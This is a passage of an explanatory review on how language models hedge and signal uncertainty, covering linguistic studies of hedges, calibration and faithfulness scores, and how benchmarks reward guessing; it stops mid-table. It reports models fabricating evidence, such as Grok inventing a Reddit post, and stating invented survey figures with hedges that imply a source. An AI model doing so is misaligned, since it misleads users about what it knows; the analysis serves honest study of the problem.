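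Some of his readers doubted that the model knows this. Brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when a person is equally convinced by both, so a difference inside a model needn't amount to awareness. Several of these readers preferred the word "confabulation", which psychologists use for false memories that people report without meaning to deceive. Hilarius Bookbinder, in *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, independently makes a similar case, comparing models to people with severe amnesia who fill the gaps in their memory with invented events. Bookbinder asked the chatbot Grok about "13 monkeys in a blender", a phrase invented for the test. Grok described a Reddit post that used it and concluded that the phrase might be a meme. Bookbinder found no such post, so Grok had hedged its conclusion but fabricated the evidence for it.

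Even if Alexander is right about how these errors arise, a guess of this kind isn't necessarily an open one. The pupil who wrote the cotton gin essay was guessing, but the essay reads as a report of what historians have found. Likewise, "40% agreed" reads as a reported result even when the figure is a guess.

The case for letting models guess openly has become stronger as their guesses have improved. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind specialised systems. A model that answered "I don't know" to all such questions would be withholding useful forecasts. It is still unclear how well this skill carries over to less traditional questions, and a forecaster may have very little to work with when guessing the results of an obscure local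 survey.

### What an open guess has to disclose

A user who reads "My guess is 40%" can tell that the figure isn't a known result, but not what it is based on. An organiser who had watched half the forms come in could say the same thing, and so could somebody who had picked a number at random. Quillien (2025), in *Experimenting With Guesses*, describes a race in which Ajax has a 40% chance of winning and Benji 38%. "Ajax" is a good guess, but it would also be a good one if Ajax had a 95% chance, so the guess alone doesn't show how far ahead the favourite is.

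If the model answers "I have no data on this survey; my guess is 40%", the user knows that it isn't in the organiser's position. She knows that it hasn't seen a partial count or a news report, and that she will have to find the result elsewhere. "I have no data on this survey" is also easier to verify than "my guess", because it is about the model's data and not its state of mind.

She still doesn't know whether the model had a base rate. If it did, the answer should include it: "I have no data on this survey, but proposals like this often get a bit less than half, so I'd guess 40%. It could easily be 25 or 55%." The claim about similar proposals also needs its own evidence.

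If the model has nothing to go on, even "I have no data on this survey; my guess is 40%" may suggest that it had a reason for choosing 40. The model would do better to say that any figure would be arbitrary, and to offer 40% only as a placeholder if the user needs one. A brief caveat is enough for a quick question, but it should be next to the number, because a user might copy only the sentence with the number into a report. This holds even if Mandelkern and Dorst are right that a speaker can state a date and admit in the next sentence that she was guessing.

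None of this wording helps if the user has already said that most respondents backed the proposal. "I have no data on this survey" would then be false, because the user has supplied some, and any sensible guess would be above 50%.

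## How people and models use hedges in real text

The arguments so far have relied mostly on invented sentences and judgements about what sounds right. Linguists also study hedges in corpora, which are collections of real speech or writing. A corpus can show how often people hedge, which words they choose and which words usually appear nearby. Both the user and the model learned what "it appears" normally means from this kind of text.

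### Birds and blue feet

Lakoff (1973) brought the word "hedge" into linguistics in *Hedges*, using it for words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy". This meaning had little to do with doubt. People treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a chicken, and a chicken as a better one than a penguin. Lakoff therefore gave statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1, using Lotfi Zadeh's theory of fuzzy sets, in which a thing can belong to a set partly. For example, an American man of 5'7" might be tall to degree 0.3 and one of 5'11" to degree 0.8.

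On this account, a hedge changes the degree to which a statement is true. "A chicken is sort of a bird" is true or nearly true, while "a cow is sort of a bird" is false. "A robin is sort of a bird" is also false, because a robin is clearly a bird. "Sort of" therefore raises middling degrees of truth and lowers the highest ones. A speaker can use it about chickens without being unsure of any fact about them.

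Lakoff's list of about sixty hedges includes "roughly" and even "very", but not "seem", "appear" or "might". One of Lakoff's examples is the statement that approximately half of all prime numbers are one more than a multiple of four. Lakoff hesitated to call this absolutely true but gave it a high degree of truth. The hedged statement is well founded, because mathematicians can prove that the proportion approaches one half.

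Other linguists soon extended the term "hedge" to words that express a speaker's commitment to a claim. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, analysed how doctors talked to each other in a large paediatric intensive-care unit. The doctors showed a great deal of uncertainty about the medicine itself, as well as about the emotional and ethical side of the work.

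Prince and colleagues divided hedges into approximators, which change the content of a claim, and shields, which weaken only the speaker's commitment to it. *Hedging*, an overview of the field from Viadrina, a German university, gives "His feet were sort of blue" as an example of an approximator and "I think his feet were blue" as an example of a shield. In the survey answer, "it appears" is the shield.

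Cosman (2021), in *Hedging in Medical Communication*, notes that critics have often called this division purely theoretical. One of them, John Skelton, thought it described sentences on a page better than it described people using language. He has a point, since a doctor who can't remember a dose might say "about 50" or "I think 50" for the same reason. The division is still useful for judging honesty because the two hedges commit a speaker to different things even when her motive is the same.

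### Reasons to hedge other than doubt

Salager-Meyer's *I Think That Perhaps You Should* cites Skelton's figure that between a third and a half of all sentences in academic writing contain a hedge. Scientists can't be in real doubt about that much of what they write, or at least not in equal doubt about all of it.

According to the linguist Ken Hyland, who has studied research articles in detail, writers use these hedges to state a claim as accurately as the evidence allows, to protect themselves if it turns out to be wrong, and to show deference to readers, who are entitled to make up their own minds. Salager-Meyer describes much the same three purposes, with the politeness directed at editors. A single "may" in a paper can serve all three at once, and even the writer probably couldn't say how much of it was doubt.

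Status and stakes also affect how much people hedge in conversation. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how people express uncertainty, reports that people hedge more when they talk to a manager, a teacher or a parent. They also hedge more about a bad financial decision than about a car breaking down, even though they can be equally unsure about either.

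Hedging habits also vary between groups. The Viadrina overview describes a comparison of student essays in which Finns hedged more than Americans, and Finnish men more than Finnish women. The latter result complicated an older view that hedging was typical of women's speech. *A contrastive study of hedging in English and Chinese academic spoken discourse* found the most hedges among people who used English as a shared second language, although they used a narrower range of words than native speakers. Native Mandarin speakers preferred hedges that refer to the speaker, while native English speakers preferred ones directed at the audience.

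Hedges of this kind show little about how unsure the writer is, but the writer usually has evidence for the claim, as a clerk does when tactfully writing "it appears that your payment is overdue". A researcher who writes "these results may suggest" to please a referee does have results. A reader who has seen thousands of such hedges will expect the next writer who hedges to have evidence too.

### "It appears that" in British writing

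One corpus study comes close to testing what lies behind the phrase in the survey answer. Grimm (2010), in *An Empirical View on Raising to Subject*, compared two constructions that grammarians had often treated as equivalent:

- "Barnett seemed to understand the formula."
- "It seemed that Barnett understood the formula."

Grimm took 200 random examples from the British National Corpus for each combination of verb ("seem" or "appear") and construction, then discarded five of the 800. In 147 (37%) of the 398 sentences with "it seems that" or "it appears that", the writer mentioned the evidence or signalled that the claim was an inference. One writer, for example, concludes from feathers on the kitchen floor that a pigeon had come down to get warm. Phrases with "from" were the most common sign, in 40 sentences, followed by "therefore" in 19.

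Grimm counted only six such signs in 397 sentences with the other construction. "Barnett seemed to understand the formula" suggests that the speaker was watching Barnett. Grimm associates this form with direct evidence but gives no count, because direct evidence rarely leaves a mark in the text that can be coded objectively. In a later talk, *Towards Understanding Raising-to-Subject* (2011), Grimm reported that the link between "it seems that" and inference or hearsay remained in a statistical model that also included the length and type of the subject.

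When people write "it appears that", they are often drawing a conclusion and showing their evidence for it. This fits the earlier argument that the phrase implies evidence. The phrase may also be used mainly in writing. Grimm looked for "seem" in an annotated part of Switchboard, a corpus of American telephone calls, and found 45 examples of "seems to" but too few of "it seems that" to analyse. If that is typical, "it appears that approximately 40% agreed" will sound to the user more like a report than like chat.

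The remaining 251 sentences, or 63%, are harder to interpret. Grimm counted a sentence only if it had an explicit sign or if the context made an inference exceptionally clear. This would leave out sentences by writers who gave their evidence two pages earlier, kept it to themselves or never had any, and the corpus can't distinguish between them. But most of the sentences that people write with this phrase mention no evidence, just like the survey answer, so the user would be wrong to treat a missing source as a warning.

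A sentence that mentions evidence isn't necessarily better. Nobody checked the kitchen for feathers, and some of Grimm's examples come from fiction. If the model had written "from the published results, it appears that approximately 40% agreed", the sentence would have counted among the 37% that mention evidence, but the answer would have contained a second fabrication.

### Counting hedges with a program

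Grimm's coding depended on someone reading each sentence. Studies of language models usually have far too much text for that, so researchers count words automatically. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, describe their procedure in enough detail to try it on the survey case. They gave models 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and measured how confident the models' explanations sounded:

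1. Remove the verdict from the start of the explanation, put the text in lower case and count the words. Ignore explanations of fewer than 20 words.
2. Count the hedges. These are any word beginning with "seem" or "appear", and the words "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain".
3. Count the boosters, which are "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely".
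4. Cancel any match that has a negation, such as "not", "no" or "never", among the three words before it.
5. Subtract the hedges from the boosters, divide by the number of words and multiply by 100.

A 50-word explanation with two hedges and one booster scores −2. The table shows how the hedge list and the negation rule apply to sentences that might appear in a longer answer about the survey.

| Sentence | Hedges counted | Why |
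|---|---|---|
| "It appears that approximately 40% agreed." | 1 | "Approximately" isn't on the list |
| "40% agreed." | 0 | No listed word |
| "I have no data on this survey; my guess is 40%." | 0 | No listed word |
| "I'm not sure, perhaps 40% agreed." | 0 | "Not" cancels "perhaps" |
| "Respondents may tick more than one box." | 1 | "May" gives permission |
| "The question appears on page two." | 1 | "Appears" means "is printed" |
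| "The survey closed in May." | 1 | In lower case, the month looks like the verb |

By this count, the open guess is no more hedged than the bare figure, and the invented "it appears" is more hedged than either. A developer who rewarded a model for a higher score would encourage the worse answer.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge several of these weaknesses. The program treats every use of an ambiguous word alike, and it only partly captures longer expressions such as "I'm not entirely sure, but". They also checked the list against their own material, reading 200 examples of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid". None was a hedge, and about two thirds passed judgement, as in "Your reaction is reasonable". They left these words out, although they had seemed plausible hedges, and warn that the same choices may not suit other subjects.

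Such choices can matter more than the effect under study. Each of the three rejected words occurred between 0.16 and 0.43 times per 100 words. The largest change in tone that van Nuenen and Sachdeva report was a shift of 0.082 per 100 words towards confidence, when a dilemma was retold in the third person. The explanations averaged about 90 words, so that is one fewer hedge, or one more booster, in about every 13 explanations. A shift that small can be detected in a very large sample, but no reader would notice it in a single answer.

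Human annotators can avoid many of the program's mistakes. For the BioScope corpus, released in 2008, linguists went through more than 20,000 sentences from radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. They marked each word that signalled speculation or negation, along with its scope, the part of the sentence it applied to. They would mark "may" in "the mass may be benign" but not in "patients may eat normally". Marking the scope matters because a sentence can state one finding flatly and hedge another.

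Two years later, 23 teams entered the CoNLL-2010 shared task, a competition that used annotated text of this kind to test programs that detect uncertainty. On a measure that penalises both missed sentences and false alarms, the best score was about 86% for biology papers but only about 60% for Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia articles were marked for what the site's editors call weasel words, phrases like "some people say" that suggest a source without naming one.

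Weasel words are closely related to the "it appears" in the survey answer. But the annotators were asked to judge the wording, not to check whether anyone had made the claim. A program that agreed with them perfectly would mark the survey answer as uncertain, along with the identical sentence written by an organiser after a partial count.

### Hedges in models' answers

Models have often hedged much less than their error rates would suggest. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT got 67% of its answers wrong and never declined to answer. It used phrases like "it appears" or "it's possible" in 7.5% of all its answers. Even if all of those hedges were in wrong answers, nearly nine in ten wrong answers had no hedge.

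Comparing that 7.5% with Skelton's third to a half of academic sentences doesn't show that people hedge several times as much as models. A journal article argues for a thesis, while the chatbot was naming a publisher, and a person asked to name a publisher might not hedge much either. Skelton's figure also counts sentences, while the 7.5% counts whole answers. For a fair comparison, people and models would need to write the same kind of text for the same kind of reader, and their hedges would need to be counted in the same way.

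Genre matters for models partly because they learn from human text. Ulmer and colleagues compared expressions of confidence in several kinds of writing and found that both the words and the percentages differed by genre. "100%" was exceptionally common in newspapers, where quoted people like to say they are completely certain. "50%" was much more common in books, Reddit comments and legal contracts than in scientific papers. A model that learns these patterns may sound more or less certain depending on the kind of text it seems to be writing, regardless of how likely its answer is to be correct.

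Researchers also tested whether models change how they hedge to suit the listener. They put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and assigned them different roles, such as an employee hoping to impress the boss or a suspect trying to allay an interrogator's suspicions. Without a role, most models expressed their confidence either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When playing a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers.

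The models differed considerably, and newer ones may behave differently again. But the questions were the same throughout, so harder questions can't explain the extra expressions of confidence. People also hedge more to their superiors, and the models seem to have learned to do the same. Users asking about a cycle lane survey won't be role-playing as monarchs. But a user who introduces herself as a council leader might still get a more hedged answer than one who says she is a student, when the model has no information for either of them.

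Hedges in a model's reasoning are no easier to interpret. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined the reasoning that three models wrote before giving their verdicts on the dilemmas. Alibaba's QwQ-32B hedged the most, at 3.91 hedges per 100 words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then had another model judge whether the reasoning included a serious attempt to test the conclusion, such as making the best case for the person the model was about to blame. A "maybe" or "possibly" didn't count as a test unless the reasoning model also considered an alternative.

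| Model | Reasoning with a serious test | Reasoning with only a weak one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22% | 64% |
| QwQ-32B | 14% | 72% |

The judging model's ratings of the quality of these tests matched human ratings 79% of the time, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between Claude and QwQ-32B is large. QwQ-32B repeatedly wrote "but wait" and went through the alternatives again without settling on a consistent view. It was also the most likely of the three models to take a side before considering both parties. Judged by its hedges, QwQ-32B would seem the most cautious of the three, although it did the least to check its conclusions.

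## Whether a model's hedges match its own uncertainty

Counting a model's hedges doesn't reveal whether they are any good. To find that out, researchers have to compare the hedges with something they ought to match. There are three candidates:

- The truth. Of the claims that a model calls probable, about the right share should turn out true. This is calibration.
- The model's own confidence. A model should sound sure when it is sure and unsure when it isn't, whether or not it is right. This is faithful uncertainty.
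- The model's evidence. A model that writes "it appears" should have something to go on.

A hedge can match a speaker's accuracy and confidence but not their evidence. A friend who says a lottery ticket "apparently lost" before hearing the result will nearly always be right and has good reason to feel sure, but doesn't have the evidence about that ticket that "apparently" implies.

### Measuring calibration

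The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers turn the wording of each statement into a confidence between 0 and 1 and group the statements by confidence. They then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its statements that were true:

ECE = sum over groups of (group size ÷ total) × |share true − average confidence|

Suppose a model makes 100 claims about surveys. It states 50 of them plainly, which readers take as 95% confidence, and 35 of those (70%) are true. It adds "probably" to the other 50, which readers take as 70% confidence, and 30 of those (60%) are true. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.25 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model, is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.175.

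A model that is right 60% of the time can also get an ECE of zero by attaching a phrase that readers take as 60% to every answer, but the phrase doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means the hedges separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

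Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used both measures on models of that year. They had people rate how confident hedged sentences sounded, trained a small program to predict the ratings, and applied it to answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.50, so its wording was no guide at all to whether it was right, and telling it to hedge when unsure raised this only to 0.53. The same instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.62 to 0.82 and cut its ECE from 0.54 to 0.20. Claude evidently had some information about its own reliability that it left out unless asked. (Refusals counted as zero confidence in the AUROC, so part of the gain may have come from declining more often.)

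Turning words into numbers is imprecise. Tao and colleagues point out that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe". A bigger problem for the survey case is that their scale doesn't account for evidence. They built it by asking models to write sentences at set levels of confidence. In one example, the moderate-confidence list included "appears to have been" and "reportedly", and the low-confidence list included "My best guess is". On such a scale, "it appears that 40% agreed" is just a more confident version of "my best guess is 40%", even though the two phrases imply different things about evidence.

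### The faithfulness score

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a score that ignores whether the answer is true. For each assertion A in an answer, it compares two numbers:

- Decisiveness, dec(A), is the probability that a reader would give to A, judging only by the wording.
- Confidence, conf(A), is 1 minus the share of repeated answers to the same question that contradict A.

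The faithfulness of an answer with *n* assertions is then:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

A model that sounds exactly as sure as it is gets 1. Hedging too much costs it as much as hedging too little.

To try this on the survey case, suppose a researcher puts the question to the model ten more times. It answers 40% four times, and 35, 38, 42, 45, 60 and 65% once each. Six of the ten answers contradict "40% agreed", so the model's confidence in that figure is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The decisiveness values in this table are only for illustration:

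| Answer | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40% agreed." | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "It appears that 40% agreed." | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| "My guess is 40%." | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The word "approximately" also changes the model's confidence. If anything within five points of 40% counts as approximately 40%, only the answers of 60% and 65% contradict "approximately 40% agreed", so the model's confidence in that claim is 0.8.

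The score ranks these answers sensibly, but the answer with "it appears" gets partial credit for sounding less sure and loses no points for the missing evidence.

To compare models, Yona and colleagues average the score so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that states everything flatly gets 0.5. Under an ordinary prompt, five models from the GPT and Gemini families scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged. When told to hedge if unsure, they sometimes did, but their hedges often didn't match their uncertainty. The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra.

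Even a score of 0.70 is weak, because a model that worded every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, though its hedges would carry no information.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied a refined version of the score to 16 models and ten sets of questions, including trivia, science, maths and common sense. With no instruction about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of five prompts for each set of questions, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62, and the wording of the instruction made little difference. Liu and colleagues then had a model write instructions for other models to reflect on their confidence before answering. These instructions improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and training can improve it too.

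Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a model more faithful. When Liu and colleagues applied two calibration techniques to four models, the models' faithfulness scores fell from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29. Across the 16 models, the link between faithfulness and calibration was weak to moderate. For most of them, faithfulness was if anything slightly higher where the calibration error was larger.

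All these scores depend on another language model to judge how decisive an answer sounds. Liu and colleagues compared such judgements with human ratings of 300 hedged answers. The correlation was 0.67 for their own set-up but only 0.21 for the one from 2024, so the earlier scores are a rough guide at best.

### Whether "perhaps" has a stable meaning

A low faithfulness score might only mean that models use hedges in their own way. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% sure, readers would misjudge its confidence at first, but they could learn what its "perhaps" meant.

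Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such habits in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They again measured confidence by repeated sampling, then averaged each model's confidence over all the sentences in which it used a given hedge. If a model writes "perhaps" in three answers and its confidence in them is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the value for "perhaps" is 0.8.

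These averages held up fairly well within a set of questions, where they differed from the model's confidence in new answers by 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied them to a different set, the error was between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so what a user learned about its hedges on one subject would be of limited use on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but the confidence behind its different hedges typically varied by only about 8% of the average, and small errors are easy to achieve when all the hedges mean much the same thing.

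Most models did rank their wordings in a similar order from one subject to the next, largely because unhedged answers differed from hedged ones. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged answers, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. If other models are like these two, a user can learn something from whether a model hedged, but much less from whether it chose "perhaps" or "it appears".

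Telling models to reflect on their uncertainty made their hedges even less distinct. In Llama 3.1 8B, the variation between wordings fell from 29% of the average to 13%. Such prompts may therefore raise faithfulness scores partly by making the model sound less sure overall, without helping it choose the right hedge for each answer. The experiment covered only short answers, and the prompts allowed at most one hedge per sentence.

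Models may hedge badly because they misjudge their own confidence or because they can't put it into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the second problem separately by giving nine models probabilities to describe. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the chance of some event, such as a flood, cancer or a sighting of the northern lights. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was.

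GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood, meaning it almost always chose stronger phrases for higher probabilities. It scored 0.37 on uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40. All nine models used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" no matter how widely the estimates were spread. Giving them summary figures instead of the 100 estimates didn't help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

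In this experiment, the spread depended on a number that works like a sample size, where a larger number represented a prediction based on more observations. GPT-5.4 could therefore express how high a probability was but not how much evidence supported it, which the user in the survey case needs to know. Its uncertainty score may be too low, though. Even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, so "somewhat certain" was often a fair description, and the score also falls when a model doesn't use all the phrases. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured the spread by its variance, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

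### Questions with something missing

In many of these experiments, researchers told models to hedge or gave them a list of phrases. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) studied the hedges that models add without being told to, and whether they add more when a question leaves out information they need.

Sadi and colleagues took 142 factual questions and made a second version of each by removing the thing it was about. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?", and the correct answer stayed the same. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered both versions: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. The researchers registered their hypotheses and planned analysis before scoring any answers, which made it harder to pick favourable comparisons afterwards.

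The sensible response to an incomplete question such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" is to ask which chief. The five models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions, at similar rates. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

Two raters labeled each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified or assertive ("definitely"). Across both versions of the questions, 75.3% of wrong answers weren't hedged. The figure ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

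| Answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers that were hedged | 24.7% |
| Right answers that were hedged | 11.1% |
| Hedged answers that were wrong | 64.0% |
| Unhedged answers that were wrong | 40.2% |
| Wrong answers to complete questions that were hedged | 22.3% |
| Wrong answers to incomplete questions that were hedged | 27.3% |

A hedge was therefore evidence that an answer was wrong, but the lack of one was only weak evidence that it was right. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, close to the chance level of 0.5, because most answers of both kinds had no hedge. In about 70% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, either both were hedged or neither was.

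The models had less information about what the incomplete questions meant, yet they hedged their wrong answers to these questions only slightly more often, and the difference could easily be due to chance. They mentioned the missing context or stated what they were assuming in only 27 of 471 attempted answers (5.7%). "If you mean Geronimo, he was Apache" would have been just as informative, and would have shown the user at once whether the model had guessed the right chief.

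Sadi and colleagues acknowledge many limits. The "qualified" class included both plain statements and answers with "likely" or "generally", so some of the 75.3% were weakly hedged. The raters at first often disagreed about hedging and had to reread the definitions and score it again. They had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and a later check changed 247 labels. Fourteen questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. All the questions were in English, and the models ran on a single cloud service with fixed settings. The models were instructed to answer concisely, which may have further discouraged hedging.

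Sadi and colleagues had also planned to ask questions repeatedly to see whether the models gave consistent answers, but didn't. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that was sure and wrong from one that was unsure and hid it.

### Questions that a model can't answer

An incomplete question often still contains clues, and the models sometimes guessed correctly. The survey case has fewer clues and is closer to the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, in which Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions that the models should mostly be unable to answer. The questions were split equally among invented people, places and works; events after the models' training data ended; very obscure facts; and documents with the relevant detail blacked out.

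Their measure, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, has three parts:

- Restraint (30% of the score) is the share of replies in which the model abstains or hedges.
- Avoiding falsehood (45%) is the share of replies that aren't both unhedged and wrong.
- Calibration (25%) is 1 minus the ECE of the unhedged answers, based on a confidence figure that the model gives afterwards.

Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Models with similar restraint could differ a lot in calibration. Four newer models each scored higher than its predecessor, by 0.05 on average, though four pairs are too few to establish a trend.

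The models were very good at noticing gaps in a document. In matched tests, they withheld an answer in 96.6% of cases when a detail was blacked out and answered correctly in 99.2% when Şenol and colleagues restored it. Their scores on invented people and places, however, ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. If the user pasted in the organisers' report with the percentage blacked out, most of these models would probably point out that it was missing, but some might still invent a percentage if they had only their training to rely on.

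The quotient scores hedged fabrications too leniently. "It appears that approximately 40% agreed" would count as restraint, just as "I have no data on this survey" would. The invented figure would get full marks on the first two parts and be excluded from the third. The program that sorted the replies was also bad at recognising hedges. Its agreement with human labels was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while two human coders agreed with each other at 0.91. The program was better at the simpler task of separating restraint from flat answers, so the scores are better evidence of how often models answer flatly than of how they hedge.

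### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for uncertainty in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One example is the Gemma-4 signal, described earlier, that tracks how familiar a name is.

How unsure a model sounds seems to depend on a separate signal. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that it corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, a pattern that can be stronger or weaker. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which boosting 20 features linked to uncertainty made a small model, Qwen3-4B, sound less sure. The effect grew with the boost for improbable events but stayed small for probable ones. The boost changed how sure the model sounded without giving it any new information about the events.

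In models, detecting that a question has no answer and reporting it also appear to be separate. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes simple classifiers applied to models' activations during maths problems, some of which had no solution. One type of classifier detected whether the problem was solvable, another detected whether the model would call it solvable, and the two relied on different directions in the activations. If the same is true of facts, a model could have an internal sign that it has no data on a survey and still write "it appears".

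It isn't clear how often such a sign exists. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors. It found that internal signals were more informative than anything in the model's output for errors that persist however the question is worded. But *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced highly confident answers through the layers of Mistral-7B and found that right and wrong ones formed in the same way, in the last few layers, with no early sign that an answer was wrong. Its method shows only which word each layer favours, so it could miss a sign that takes some other form.

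### Inventing the same figure every time

Repeated sampling detects ignorance only if a model that doesn't know the answer keeps changing it, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday, and some models don't. Huang and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and collected the wrong answers to which the models gave a probability of at least 95%. They then sampled ten more answers to each of those questions. In 68.4% of cases, the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

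Such confident errors occurred on only 2.5% to 9.3% of all questions, but looking for disagreement between answers can't catch errors the model repeats. One common check, semantic entropy, measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in the original models and 0.51 after instruction training. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) gives a medical example in which Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose the same wrong answer, and argues that measuring uncertainty can't solve this problem.

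Suppose, then, that all ten repeated answers about the survey had been 40%. The model's measured confidence would be 1 instead of 0.4, and the faithfulness scores would change as follows:

| Answer | Four of ten samples say 40% | All ten say 40% |
|---|---|---|
| "40% agreed." | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| "It appears that 40% agreed." | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "My guess is 40%." | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The invented answer stated without a hedge now gets a perfect score, and the answer presented as a guess gets the worst score, although the model has no more evidence than before. It may produce 40 every time only because its training made that number much more likely than any other to follow the wording of the question.

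The model's consistency doesn't show that it has learned anything about surveys like this, because a model with a good base rate would probably be less consistent. If votes on cycle lanes usually come out anywhere between 20 and 60%, a model whose answers reflected that range would give a different figure nearly every time and be scored as unsure. A model that always answers 40% would be scored as more confident, even though it has learned less about how such votes turn out.

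A better reply is that a person who is sincerely certain of a false memory isn't being dishonest, so perhaps a model that is "certain" of 40% isn't either. Such a model may well not be hiding any doubt. But honesty, as defined at the start, also covers a speaker's grounds, and a person with a false memory at least seems to remember something. The consistency of the model's answers shows only that it would write the same thing again, not that it has anything like an apparent memory, and "40% agreed" still makes the user think the model has seen the result.

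Kim and colleagues reword the question about ten times and vary the instructions, which is a more demanding test than repeating it. If any version produces the right answer, they treat the knowledge as accessible to the model. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. This works well for names, but a model can get a percentage right by luck. If the organisers' count came to 45%, one of the varied answers in the earlier example would have matched it, and the test would have treated the result as accessible to the model.

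Kim and colleagues don't count low-confidence answers such as "I am not sure but maybe" as hallucinations, because readers can tell from the wording that the model may be wrong. If no version of the question produces the right answer, one such reply is enough to keep the whole question out of that category. "It appears that approximately 40% agreed" also signals doubt, but it implies that the model has a source. Checking this requires finding out what information the model had, such as a search result, a file or something the user told it.

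## How scoring and training shape hedges

Models hedge badly partly because developers rarely reward them for hedging well. Most of the tests developers use give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues compare these tests to exams scored the same way. A student who wants the best mark on such an exam should answer every question and, if asked for a date, should write "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn".

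### Why tests reward guessing

"I don't know" always scores zero, while any answer that might be right has an expected score above zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. With the five-person base rate, "40%" has a 2% chance of matching the survey result, so its expected score is 0.02, which is higher than the score for an honest "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark each reply out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An invented percentage could therefore get a better mark than "I don't know".

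Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA:

| Replies | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
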